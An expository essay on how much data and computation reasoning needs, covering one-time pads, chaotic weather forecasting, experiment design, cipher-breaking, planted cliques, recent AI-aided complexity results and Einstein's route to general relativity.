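Suppose the message is 1011. The sender tosses a coin for each digit to make a secret key, say 0110, and then changes every digit of the message where the key has a 1. The result is 1101, and a recipient with the key can reverse the changes. An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 knows that if the message was 0000, the key was 1101, and if the message was 1111, the key was 0010. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one key, and each key has probability 1/16. The intercepted digits therefore have probability 1/16 under every message:

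P(1101 | any message) = 1/16

The eavesdropper's posterior over messages equals the prior, and the mutual information between the message and the intercepted digits is zero. Trying every key would only produce a list of all 16 possible messages. An eavesdropper who already thought 1011 was likely may still guess correctly, but the interception hasn't improved the guess.

The result is exact only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If the sender reuses the key for a second message, the eavesdropper can compare the two encrypted versions to see where the original messages differ, because the key has the same effect on both. If the coin used to generate the key lands heads 51% of the time, each digit leaks about 0.0003 bits, and the problem becomes one of heavy noise. Most everyday ciphers use short keys, which makes them breakable in principle.

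Information can also be lost by accident. A ledger that records only that two payments came to 12 pounds doesn't show whether they were 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. A cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature gives the same thermometer reading whether it started at 70 degrees or 90. The missing fact may have left a trace elsewhere, such as a receipt for one of the payments. Finding that receipt counts as a new observation, even though it describes an old event.

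### How chaos uses up precision

In a chaotic system, small differences between two starting states grow exponentially until the states no longer resemble each other. If errors double every few days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one doubling time. Halving the error means knowing each measured quantity to one more binary digit, so each doubling uses up one bit of initial precision.

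In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated the doubling time for weather from 100 days of forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. He compared forecasts issued on different days for the same date, using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly 5.5 km up. Small differences between forecasts doubled in about 2.4 days. Larger ones grew more slowly and levelled off at about 110 metres.

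If a forecast is useful until its error reaches half of that limit, Lorenz's growth formula gives the useful period for an initial error of E metres:

days = 2.4 × log₂((110 − E) / E)

| Initial error | Extra bits of precision per measurement | Days until the error reaches 55 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | 8.0 |
| 5 m | 1 | 10.5 |
| 1 m | 3.3 | 16.2 |
| 1 cm | 10 | 32.2 |
| 0.001 mm | 23.3 | 64.1 |

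Instruments ten million times as precise would extend the forecast from about a week to about two months. A faster computer can't provide that extra precision, so it has to come from measurements.

Even this table is too optimistic, because it assumes that errors at every scale grow at the same rate. Lorenz pointed out that errors in thunderstorms and other small features double in hours or minutes, and that no regular network will ever observe all of these features. His earlier work indicated that after about a day, these small-scale errors would disturb the large-scale pattern as much as the measurement errors of the time did, even if the large scales had been observed perfectly. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) therefore treats the large-scale doubling time as only an upper limit on the doubling time at smaller scales.

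A 2019 estimate by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, is accordingly lower. They ran ten forecasts in the same high-resolution model, from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty. In one case, by day 15, the forecasts differed about as much as randomly chosen days from that time of year. The researchers concluded that a tenfold improvement in the starting conditions would add up to 5 days to the current useful range of about 10. That is up to 1.5 days per bit, compared with 2.4 in the table. If every further tenfold improvement added half as many days as the last, all the improvements together, including the first, would add less than 10 days.

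Some recent research challenges the traditional limit of about two weeks on weather forecasting. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran a forecast with GraphCast, an AI weather model, and compared it with the actual weather. They then adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this process many times. Forecasts from the adjusted conditions had 86% less error at ten days, and some skill remained beyond 30 days.

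However, the adjustments used up to 32 days of later weather, which no forecaster has in advance. When Vonich and Hakim tuned the starting conditions using only the first 14 days, errors afterwards grew at about the usual rate and the advantage disappeared near day 30, roughly as expected from an ordinary forecast begun around day 14. Another AI model, Pangu-Weather, gained at most 21% from the same starting conditions, so much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim showed that good starting conditions exist for GraphCast, but it is still unknown whether anyone could find them in time.

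AI weather models are a reason not to conclude too quickly that data are insufficient. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. Current models rival the best physics-based forecasts after training on about 40 years. The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out the fastest and smallest motions. They think the models learn how those motions usually affect large-scale weather, without the rapid error growth that comes from following them in detail. When they ran versions of Pangu-Weather with shorter time steps, forecast skill fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

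The old estimate was wrong by a huge factor, but chaos still limits forecasts even with 40 years of data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in several AI weather models double every 1.5 to 2.3 days.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to infer earlier weather from later weather. One stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing smooth away small differences, and reversing those processes magnifies every error. An AI model can apparently recover the broad pattern of last week's weather, but the fine detail is lost, much like the tea's starting temperature.

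The practical remedy for chaos is to keep taking measurements. Weather forecasting centres do this throughout the day and start new forecasts from the results, which restores the precision lost as errors in the earlier forecasts grow.

### What a chosen observation adds

An experiment can show whether A causes B or B causes A, which even a million passive readings could not. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to force A to +1 or −1, and then measures B. If A causes B, then B will scatter around the forced value with variance 1. If B causes A, then B will scatter around zero with variance 2, whatever the coin showed. On average, each trial provides 0.5 bits of evidence for the correct hypothesis if A is the cause and 0.94 bits if B is. About 13 trials are enough to turn even odds into 99% confidence.

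The experimenter must set A to +1 rather than wait for it to take that value. If B causes A, a naturally high A is evidence that B was high, but an A that the experimenter set high is no evidence about B.

It also matters which quantity the experimenter sets. The table gives the results for the three equivalent diagrams:

| Experiment | A → B → C | A ← B → C | A ← B ← C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | B and C change | Nothing else changes | Nothing else changes |
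| Set B | C changes | A and C change | A changes |
| Set C | Nothing else changes | Nothing else changes | A and B change |

Setting B always identifies the diagram. Setting A can leave two candidates, and repeating it a thousand times would leave the same two.

The number of possible results limits how much we can learn from any experiment. A result can't provide more information than its entropy, which is at most log₂k bits when there are k distinguishable outcomes. Identifying the correct one of three equally probable diagrams takes 1.58 bits. Setting B has three distinct outcomes and provides all 1.58 bits, while setting A has two and provides 0.92 on average. A telescope image has a much higher limit but, like a webcam frame, may provide far less information than that limit allows.

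### Cavendish's balance

The attraction between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to show, but Henry Cavendish, an English scientist, measured the same kind of force in the 1790s. He hung a long rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, and placed lead balls of about 160 kg each near the small ones. The Earth's pull could not turn the rod because the wire carried its weight, but the wire twisted so easily that a tiny sideways force could turn it. A closed case kept out draughts, and Cavendish watched through telescopes from outside.

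The force was about 0.15 millionths of a newton, over 50,000 times the attraction between two apples half a metre apart, but only one fifty-millionth of a small ball's weight. It turned the rod by about a quarter of a degree, moving the ends about 4 mm. titotal uses the experiment to show how much equipment such a measurement needs, but says that the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree, apparently confusing the angle with the ratio of forces.

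Cavendish could also move the heavy balls to the opposite sides of the small ones and see whether the rod turned the other way. It should if lead attracts lead, but moving the lead should make no difference if objects fall only because the room is accelerating upwards. The three frames of the apple could not distinguish these hypotheses, but the balance was built so that the two would predict different results. The balance also gave the Earth's mass, one of the quantities the webcam's owner would have needed from another source.

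### Choosing where to look

Someone who chooses what to test can need far fewer observations than someone relying on passive data, even when the passive data would eventually give the answer. Suppose a type of thread snaps at some load between 0 and 1,000 grams, and each test shows only whether a fresh piece survives a given load. The tester starts at 500 grams, goes to 250 if the thread snaps or 750 if it holds, and keeps halving the remaining range. Ten tests locate the threshold to within a gram, and twenty to within a milligram.

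Someone who only receives reports of random loads needs about 2,000 of them to narrow the threshold to a one-gram gap on average, and about two million to narrow it to a milligram. After the first thousand, the next random load has only about a 1 in 500 chance of falling inside the remaining gap, so the reasoner can already predict almost every result. If e is the desired precision as a fraction of the whole range, the number of random loads needed grows like 1/e, while the number needed when the reasoner chooses each load grows like log₂(1/e).

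Computer scientists call this approach active learning. It works so well here because every result rules out everything on one side of the test load. A combination lock is different, because a failed attempt usually rules out only the combination tried. Opening a lock with a million equally probable combinations takes about half a million attempts on average, whatever order someone tries them in.

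*Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (Huang, Flammia and Preskill, 2022) proves results about how many experiments it takes to learn how a quantum device behaves when the experimenter doesn't know what any of its controls do. In the worst case, the device behaves like a maze in which only one sequence of actions leads anywhere, so ten controls and sequences of twenty steps require on the order of 10²⁰ experiments. If the experimenter already has a suitable set of starting states and measurements, the number grows only with the square of the sequence length.

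Sometimes no available experiment can answer the question. In one example, a device starts in a completely random state. Either its controls work as intended, or each control replaces the state with another random one. Every sequence of actions ends in a fifty-fifty reading in both cases, so the experimenter can correctly predict the odds of each reading but can never find out whether the controls need repair. Adding a control that prepares a definite starting state would make it possible to distinguish the two cases.

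### Do experiments or intelligence limit discovery?

These results bear on an older argument about how fast a superintelligence could make discoveries. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins by email and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly argued that nobody could discover how cells age, or design a working fusion reactor, by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Even physicists a thousand times smarter, he wrote, would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He also pointed out that experiments on living things take months or years, and that simulations have to be checked against real cells, which live at their usual speed. He did expect AI to accelerate science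 and to ask questions that no human would.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and the one Kelly attacked. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task when something else may be in short supply. Extra pilots, for example, don't help an air force that has run out of planes. The other limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data and chaos. Particle physicists already have many theories and too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

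Amodei guesses that AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, and make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He objects to seeing AI as only a tool for analysing the data people give it, since it could also design experiments and direct the people or robots that carry them out.

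The thread example shows how far better planning can reduce the waiting. Suppose that each test takes a month, but a laboratory can run several at once. All of these plans locate the threshold to within a gram:

| Months | Tests per month | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Cutting the time from ten months to two takes about six times as many tests, which might be worthwhile for someone with money and robots. Cutting it from two months to one takes more than sixteen times as many again. Nothing in the table takes less than a month. This fits Amodei's picture of an unavoidable delay alongside a great deal of parallel work, and it suggests that Kelly was right about the delay but may have overestimated how many delays must happen in sequence.

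Better reasoning can also find more in data that already exist. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The example only partly supports the point. In 2005, researchers comparing existing DNA databases noticed that parts of these bacterial sequences matched viruses, and somebody could have looked for those matches sooner. But showing that the sequences protect bacteria and turning them into a reliable tool both took laboratory experiments.

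Weather forecasting is stronger evidence for the same view, because the 40 years of records already contained the useful information. It also exposes a gap in Kelly's argument. He is right that thinking about possible data doesn't produce the data, but he assumes without showing that the existing literature on ageing or fusion is insufficient. It is insufficient if two serious explanations fit everything published so far but imply different actions. For many questions nobody has checked whether this is the case, and more intelligence should help with checking.

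titotal thinks that an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same information, but not without the experiments. Given the arguments about identifiability, that seems right. More thought can reveal that two theories are tied and suggest the cheapest test that would separate them. Someone still has to run the test.

Ageing research is a hard case for both sides. Amodei thinks human lifespans could double, but notes that people might not know it had happened within the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers. A superintelligence could have good reasons for ranking the right drug first long before anyone could rely on it to add 70 years of life. Amodei suggests that reliable biological markers of ageing would allow much faster experiments. Old blood samples from people whose ages at death are on record might help researchers find such markers without a long wait.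 But a marker that predicts lifespan in untreated people may be only a symptom of ageing, in which case a drug that improves the marker wouldn't lengthen anyone's life. As with A and B, it would take a trial to find out whether changing one changes the other.

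## If the data fix the answer, can it be computed?

Sometimes the data already determine the answer, but working it out takes too long. Ciphers give the clearest examples, because we can measure both the evidence and the computation required.

### Solving a cryptogram

A simple substitution cipher, the kind newspapers print as puzzles, replaces every A in the message with some other letter, every B with another, and so on. The key is the list of replacements. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so a reader who knows nothing about the key starts with 88 bits of uncertainty.

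The evidence comes from the regularity of English. Specifying a random letter takes 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a letter of ordinary text takes only about 1.5 bits on average. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. It means that a string of n random letters has a chance of about 2^(−3.2n) of reading as English. A wrong key turns the cryptogram into something roughly random, so the expected number of wrong keys that still give readable English is

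2^88 × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88 − 3.2n)

After 20 letters, about 17 million wrong keys still fit, though many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. After 28 letters the expected number is below one, and after 40 it is about one trillionth. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, called the length at which the expected number reaches one the unicity distance.

Trying every key at a billion a second would take 13 billion years, but people can solve these puzzles in one short sitting. They can do it because a partly correct key gives partly correct text. A solver who guesses that a common three-letter word is "the" can soon see whether those letters fit elsewhere in the text and, if they do, keep them while working on the others.

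AES-128, a cipher used all over the internet, gives no such hints. It encrypts data in 128-bit blocks using a 128-bit key. Suppose an eavesdropper has one block in both its original and its encrypted form. A wrong key encrypts the original to the same result with a probability of about 2^−128, and there are 2^128 keys, so about one wrong key should fit by chance. With a second known block, the expected number of wrong keys that fit both falls to about 2^−128, so two blocks almost certainly fix the key.

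But a key with 127 of its 128 digits right gives output that looks as wrong as any other wrong key's. No published method is much faster than trying the keys one by one, which takes up to 2^128 trials, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion billion trials a second, that would take about 11 trillion years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced a better attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack does not affect any system in use.

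This is nearly the reverse of the falling apple. The two blocks justify near certainty about the key, and anyone who came across the right key could confirm it in an instant. Yet a real eavesdropper has no way to rank it above the others before testing it. With a one-time pad, even unlimited computing would not help. The laws of physics seem closer to the newspaper puzzle, since a roughly correct law makes roughly correct predictions, which a physicist can use to improve it.

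### Why nobody can run Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, because it weighs the predictions of every program, and some programs run forever without making a prediction. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop.

For example, a short program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and give an answer only if it finds one. The program runs forever if the hypothesis is true, so determining whether it will ever answer requires settling the hypothesis. Solomonoff induction needs the solution to every problem of this kind.

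One can approximate the ideal prediction by running all the programs side by side for longer and longer, and including each program's prediction when it arrives. The result approaches the ideal, but nobody can tell how close it is, because a short program with a large weight might still produce a prediction.

Finzi and colleagues explain a related theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any set of axioms, there is some length L such that no one can prove from those axioms that a particular string has Kolmogorov complexity above L, even though nearly all long strings do. Otherwise, a program could search through the proofs for the first such string and print it. For a large enough L, that program would be shorter than L, which contradicts the proof it had found. In practice, L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A physicist who finds a 5,000-bit program that reproduces three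 webcam frames can show anyone that it works. But if no 10,000-bit program reproduces them, that is probably impossible to prove.

A bounded version of Solomonoff induction considers only programs of at most L bits and stops each one after T steps. That makes it computable, but each prediction can take about 2^L × T steps. With programs of up to 100 bits and a million steps each, that is more than 10³⁶ steps. Hutter's most optimistic guess for the length of a complete theory of physics was about 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, and there are about 10^4,800 programs of that length.

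The bounded version also has a weaker guarantee. It predicts nearly as well as the best program on its list, but the list may not include the true law. A program that simulates the world exactly can be short because it uses a simple but slow method, and the time limit excludes it. This gives an even larger advantage to fast approximations, such as the ray tracer that accounted for the apple's fall without a theory of gravity.

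A less strict alternative, based on work by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Taking a thousand times as many steps then counts the same as being about 10 bits longer. This keeps slow programs on the list, but it favours worlds that are quick to compute, and ours may not be one of them.

### A clique hidden in a crowd

The same difficulty occurs in ordinary statistics, where the standard example is the planted clique problem. Someone tosses a coin for each pair among a million people to decide whether they are friends, then secretly chooses a group and makes all its members friends with one another. The task is to find this group, called a clique, from the list of friendships.

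Small cliques also arise by chance. In a crowd of n people, the largest of these has about 2 log₂n members, or about 40 for a million people. A hidden clique of 50 would almost certainly be the only one of its size, so the list of friendships identifies it. But finding it by checking every group of 40 would take about 10¹⁹² checks.

Faster methods need a larger clique. The simplest looks for people with unusually many friends. In a crowd of a million, a typical person has 500,000 friends, give or take 500. Belonging to a clique of 5,000 adds about 2,500 friends, which stands out, but a clique of 50 adds only about 25, too few to distinguish from normal variation.

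Better algorithms combine weak clues from many people, but Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that no known polynomial-time algorithm (one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n) works until the clique has on the order of √n members. Among the fastest algorithms, whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of friendships, the previous best needed about 0.61√n members. Kunisky and Mao's algorithm needs 0.33√n and takes about n^2.37 steps. For a million people, these thresholds are roughly 610 and 330 members, although the theorems apply only as n grows without limit.

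More computation can lower the threshold further. If someone guesses one member of the clique correctly, only that person's friends remain as candidates. This halves the crowd without removing anyone from the clique, so the clique is easier to find. Each extra guess reduces the smallest detectable clique by a factor of about 1.4 but multiplies the running time by roughly √n. With a fixed number of guesses, the smallest detectable clique is still on the order of √n.

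According to the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can find cliques much smaller than √n. The evidence is decades of failed attempts, along with proofs that several broad families of algorithms can't find them. A method outside those families might still succeed.

Some hidden patterns have no such gap. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) studies a version in which each pair of people comes with a noisy number instead of a yes or no. It finds a gap for cliques, assuming the conjecture, but none for stars, where one person has links to many others, or for perfect matchings, where everyone is in exactly one pair. The number of possible matchings is enormous, so a huge hypothesis space doesn't by itself make the search hard.

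### Information for an observer in a hurry

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity take no account of how long an observer needs to find a pattern. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed measures that do. They start with description length and add a time limit. Of all the probability models that run within the limit, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

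The first term, epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), is the amount of structure such an observer can learn from the data. The second, time-bounded entropy, is the part that remains unpredictable to that observer.

The two measures give a sensible account of pseudorandom numbers. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The table compares a million coin tosses with a million digits generated from a 128-bit seed.

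| Measure | Coin tosses | Pseudorandom digits |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000,000 bits | 128 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 1,000,000 bits | at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Epiplexity | close to zero | close to zero |

The pseudorandom digits contain only 128 bits of surprise for an observer with unlimited computing, but for one with limited time they are as unpredictable as the coin tosses and contain almost nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues prove this by showing that any fast model able to compress the digits noticeably would also be a fast test for distinguishing them from coin tosses, and by the definition of pseudorandomness no such test exists.

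Each string from the generator has a short, fast program that prints it, namely the generator with the right seed written in. The new measures average over all seeds, so the observer has to choose a model before knowing which seed produced the digits. Finding the seed afterwards is much like finding an AES key.

Computation can also create structure that an observer can use. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules and the starting grid to predict everything that follows. An observer who can't run the simulation that far can predict better by learning which shapes tend to appear, such as gliders, which travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes more bits to write down than the rules do, although the rules generated all of it. By classical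 measures it adds almost no information, because a fixed calculation can't add meaningfully to the information in its input.

This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. A superintelligence could discover a lot about what general relativity implies by thinking for a long time, but it would gain no evidence that the theory is true.

The new measures are also difficult to calculate. The researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data. In one method, they add up how far a network's loss during training exceeds its final level. This roughly assumes that the extra loss reflects structure the network has yet to learn. They have proved that epiplexity can grow without limit, but only at a logarithmic rate, far more slowly than it seems to grow in real data. The proof also assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which nobody has proved.

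### A machine that has to predict itself

A different limit applies even to a reasoner with unlimited computing power, because the reasoner is part of the world it is trying to understand. In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), Wolpert defined an inference device as anything that someone can set up to address a yes-or-no question and that ends by giving an answer. The definition covers observing, predicting and remembering, and assumes nothing about the laws of physics. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

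Every device has something it can't infer, such as the opposite of its own answer. If someone asks the device "Will your answer be no?", both yes and no are wrong.

Wolpert also proved that two devices can't each infer the other's answers if they can be set up independently. Suppose device A has to work out whether B's answer is yes, and B has to work out whether A's answer is no. For both to be correct, A's answer would have to match B's, and B's would have to be the opposite of A's, which is impossible. So at most one device can infer the answers of all the others.

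These theorems rule out an omniscient machine, but not a superintelligent one. A question that one device can't answer may be easy for another. The proof gives no reason to think that a machine inside the universe couldn't discover the strength of gravity, because that strength doesn't depend on what any device concludes about it. The theorems also concern guaranteed correctness, and a machine without that guarantee could still be right nearly all the time.

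### Could better algorithms remove these limits?

The counting bound on how many hypotheses a record can distinguish, the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction, and Wolpert's results are all theorems, so no future algorithm can overcome them. It is only a conjecture that breaking AES or finding a planted clique is hard, and in 2026 AI systems began to refute conjectures of this kind.

The best-known one, that P is not equal to NP, is still open. If it is true, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), writes that he believes it but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. A commenter, Patrick, objects that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months or even days, and that people could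 once have dismissed other famous problems as hopeless for similar reasons.

A proof that P does or does not equal NP might not determine what a superintelligence could do in practice. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use. Or P could differ from NP while existing software handles the cases people care about.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved two other standard assumptions. The textbook method for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, takes about n² steps. The textbook method for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of n places, takes about n³. After decades of only slight improvements, many researchers assumed that neither exponent could be lowered. The paper lowered them to 1.9992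 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model discovered the main algorithm without human input during a session on a different problem, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended it.

The savings are tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and it takes about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to halve the work. These figures ignore the fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The theoretical consequences are larger, because researchers had already shown that a faster method for either problem would give faster methods for many others. They had taken this as evidence that all of the problems were hard, but it now means that the new algorithm gives faster methods for a long list of them.

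Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis and Anthropic followed with its own paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting n switches to obey a list of rules, each involving up to three switches. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n.

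This too changes nothing for any puzzle someone could actually solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to trying every setting whenever there are fewer than 2^131,071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, reach a similar conclusion for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. The proof guarantees no improvement over trying every setting for these puzzles until the number of switches and rules has over a billion digits when written in binary.

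Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many results built on the hypothesis still hold in a weaker form, with slightly smaller exponents, under an assumption from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict.

The Unique Games Conjecture is the claim that, for certain puzzles, even telling the nearly solvable ones from the hopeless ones is as hard as any problem in NP. In January 2026, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch thought a proof was 10 to 20 years away, but it took about seven months, he writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). The planted clique conjecture remains open, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) uses it and a second assumption to build a new encryption system.

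On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

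The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the statement, have always existed. Finding them took better reasoning but no new facts about the world. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that people mistake the limits of their own ingenuity for limits on intelligence. We trust many ciphers because human experts have failed to break them, which is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do than about what people could do. But no algorithm can show whether the three-letter cryptogram XQZ stands for "cat" or "dog".

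## How did Einstein reach general relativity from so few observations?

When Albert Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, Newtonian gravity had only one well-known conflict with observation. Yudkowsky treats this as evidence that a good enough reasoner needs far less data than scientists usually demand. But Einstein also knew a great deal of physics, most of which nobody could infer from watching an apple fall.

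### What Einstein had to work with

The conflict concerned Mercury's orbit, which slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this turning per century. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, put the remainder at 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. General relativity accounts for 43 arcseconds.

Einstein also had special relativity, his 1905 theory, in which light has the same speed for every observer and no influence travels faster. Newtonian gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the two theories were incompatible. The evidence for this conflict came from experiments on light and electricity, not from measurements of gravity.

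He also knew that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, whatever they are made of. Newton had confirmed this to one part in a thousand and Loránd Eötvös to one part in a billion, according to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). For someone who thought the ratio of two bodies' accelerations might be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, Eötvös's result supplies about 29 bits of evidence for exact equality.

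Those 29 bits count against many theories, but they don't favour general relativity over Newton's theory, which takes equal fall as given. Einstein's first attempt to fit gravity into special relativity failed because it made a body's rate of fall depend on its sideways motion and internal energy. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, calls equal fall perhaps the most significant empirical result that guided Einstein.

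Physicists could use Mercury's orbit to help choose between complete theories, and by 1914 they had two new ones. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had published an early version of general relativity in 1913, and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory compatible with special relativity. The table treats the 5 arcseconds as the standard deviation of a bell curve.

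| Explanation | Extra turning per century | Evidence for general relativity over this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian gravity, with nothing hidden | 0 | 58 bits |
| Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 theory | 18 arcseconds | 21 bits |
| Nordström's theory | 7 arcseconds the wrong way | 78 bits |
| Newtonian gravity with an unseen planet | anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds | 2.9 bits |

The last row is the explanation astronomers took seriously. Urbain Le Verrier had helped discover Neptune by working out what unseen planet could be disturbing Uranus. He explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet near the Sun that came to be called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, but Mercury's orbit is only weak evidence against it, because its mass could be adjusted to fit almost any result. Unseen matter could make the other theories fit too. The 58, 21 and 78 bits therefore count only for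 someone with independent reasons to think there is no unseen matter there, such as astronomers' failure to find Vulcan during eclipses.

### Four requirements

Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, lists four main requirements that Einstein set for his theory in 1912:

- It must agree with Newton's theory when gravity is weak and matter moves slowly.
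- It must conserve energy and momentum.
- It must include the equivalence principle, that the effects of uniform gravity are the same as those of steady acceleration.
- Its equations must keep the same form in any system of coordinates, a property called general covariance.

The equivalence principle explains why all objects fall at the same rate. If someone lets go of two objects in an accelerating spaceship, the floor rises to meet both, so it can't matter what they are made of. By August 1912 Einstein was convinced that gravity is part of the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point of space and time that determines the distances and durations between nearby events.

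He still needed an equation for how matter affects the metric. In Newton's theory, the second derivatives of a single quantity, the gravitational potential, are proportional to the density of matter. The natural generalisation sets some combination of the metric's second derivatives proportional to the energy-momentum tensor, written T, which describes the density and flow of energy and momentum. If the second derivatives enter only in simple proportion, as they do in Newton's equation, the combination has to be

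a × (Ricci tensor) + b × (metric) × R

where the Ricci tensor is a measure of curvature with ten components, R is a single number calculated from it, and a and b are constants.

Conservation then fixes the ratio of b to a. The divergence of T, which measures how much energy and momentum appears or disappears at a point, must be zero, so the left side of the equation must have zero divergence too. The divergence of the Ricci tensor is always half the rate of change of R, and that of the second term is b times the rate of change of R. The two cancel only if a/2 + b = 0, so b is −a/2. Agreement with Newton's theory fixes the remaining constant:

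Ricci tensor − ½ × metric × R = (8πG/c⁴) × T

The left side is now called the Einstein tensor. G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Norton points out that this is still the most familiar way to arrive at the equations.

### Lovelock's theorem

The derivation assumed that second derivatives enter in simple proportion. A more complicated formula might also have zero divergence, and in 1915 nobody had ruled that out. Several mathematicians worked on the question from 1917 onwards. Lovelock (1971), in *The Einstein Tensor and Its Generalizations*, settled it by listing every possibility. In four dimensions, the only symmetric, divergence-free tensors of this kind that can be built from the metric and its first two derivatives are the Einstein tensor and the metric itself. Lovelock (1972) showed that the result holds even without assuming symmetry. The left side of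 the equation must therefore be

r × (Einstein tensor) + q × (metric)

with two constants, r and q, left to measure. The strength of gravity fixes r. The other term is the cosmological constant, which Einstein added in 1917 and which astronomers now use to describe the accelerating expansion of the universe.

The theorem narrows an unlimited number of possible equations to a choice of two numbers, but this depends on its assumptions. Ishak (2018), in *Testing General Relativity in Cosmology*, sorts most rival theories by the assumption they drop. Some add another field alongside the metric, some use higher derivatives, and others add dimensions or let distant points affect each other directly. Allowing higher derivatives brings back infinitely many theories, even if the metric is the only field.

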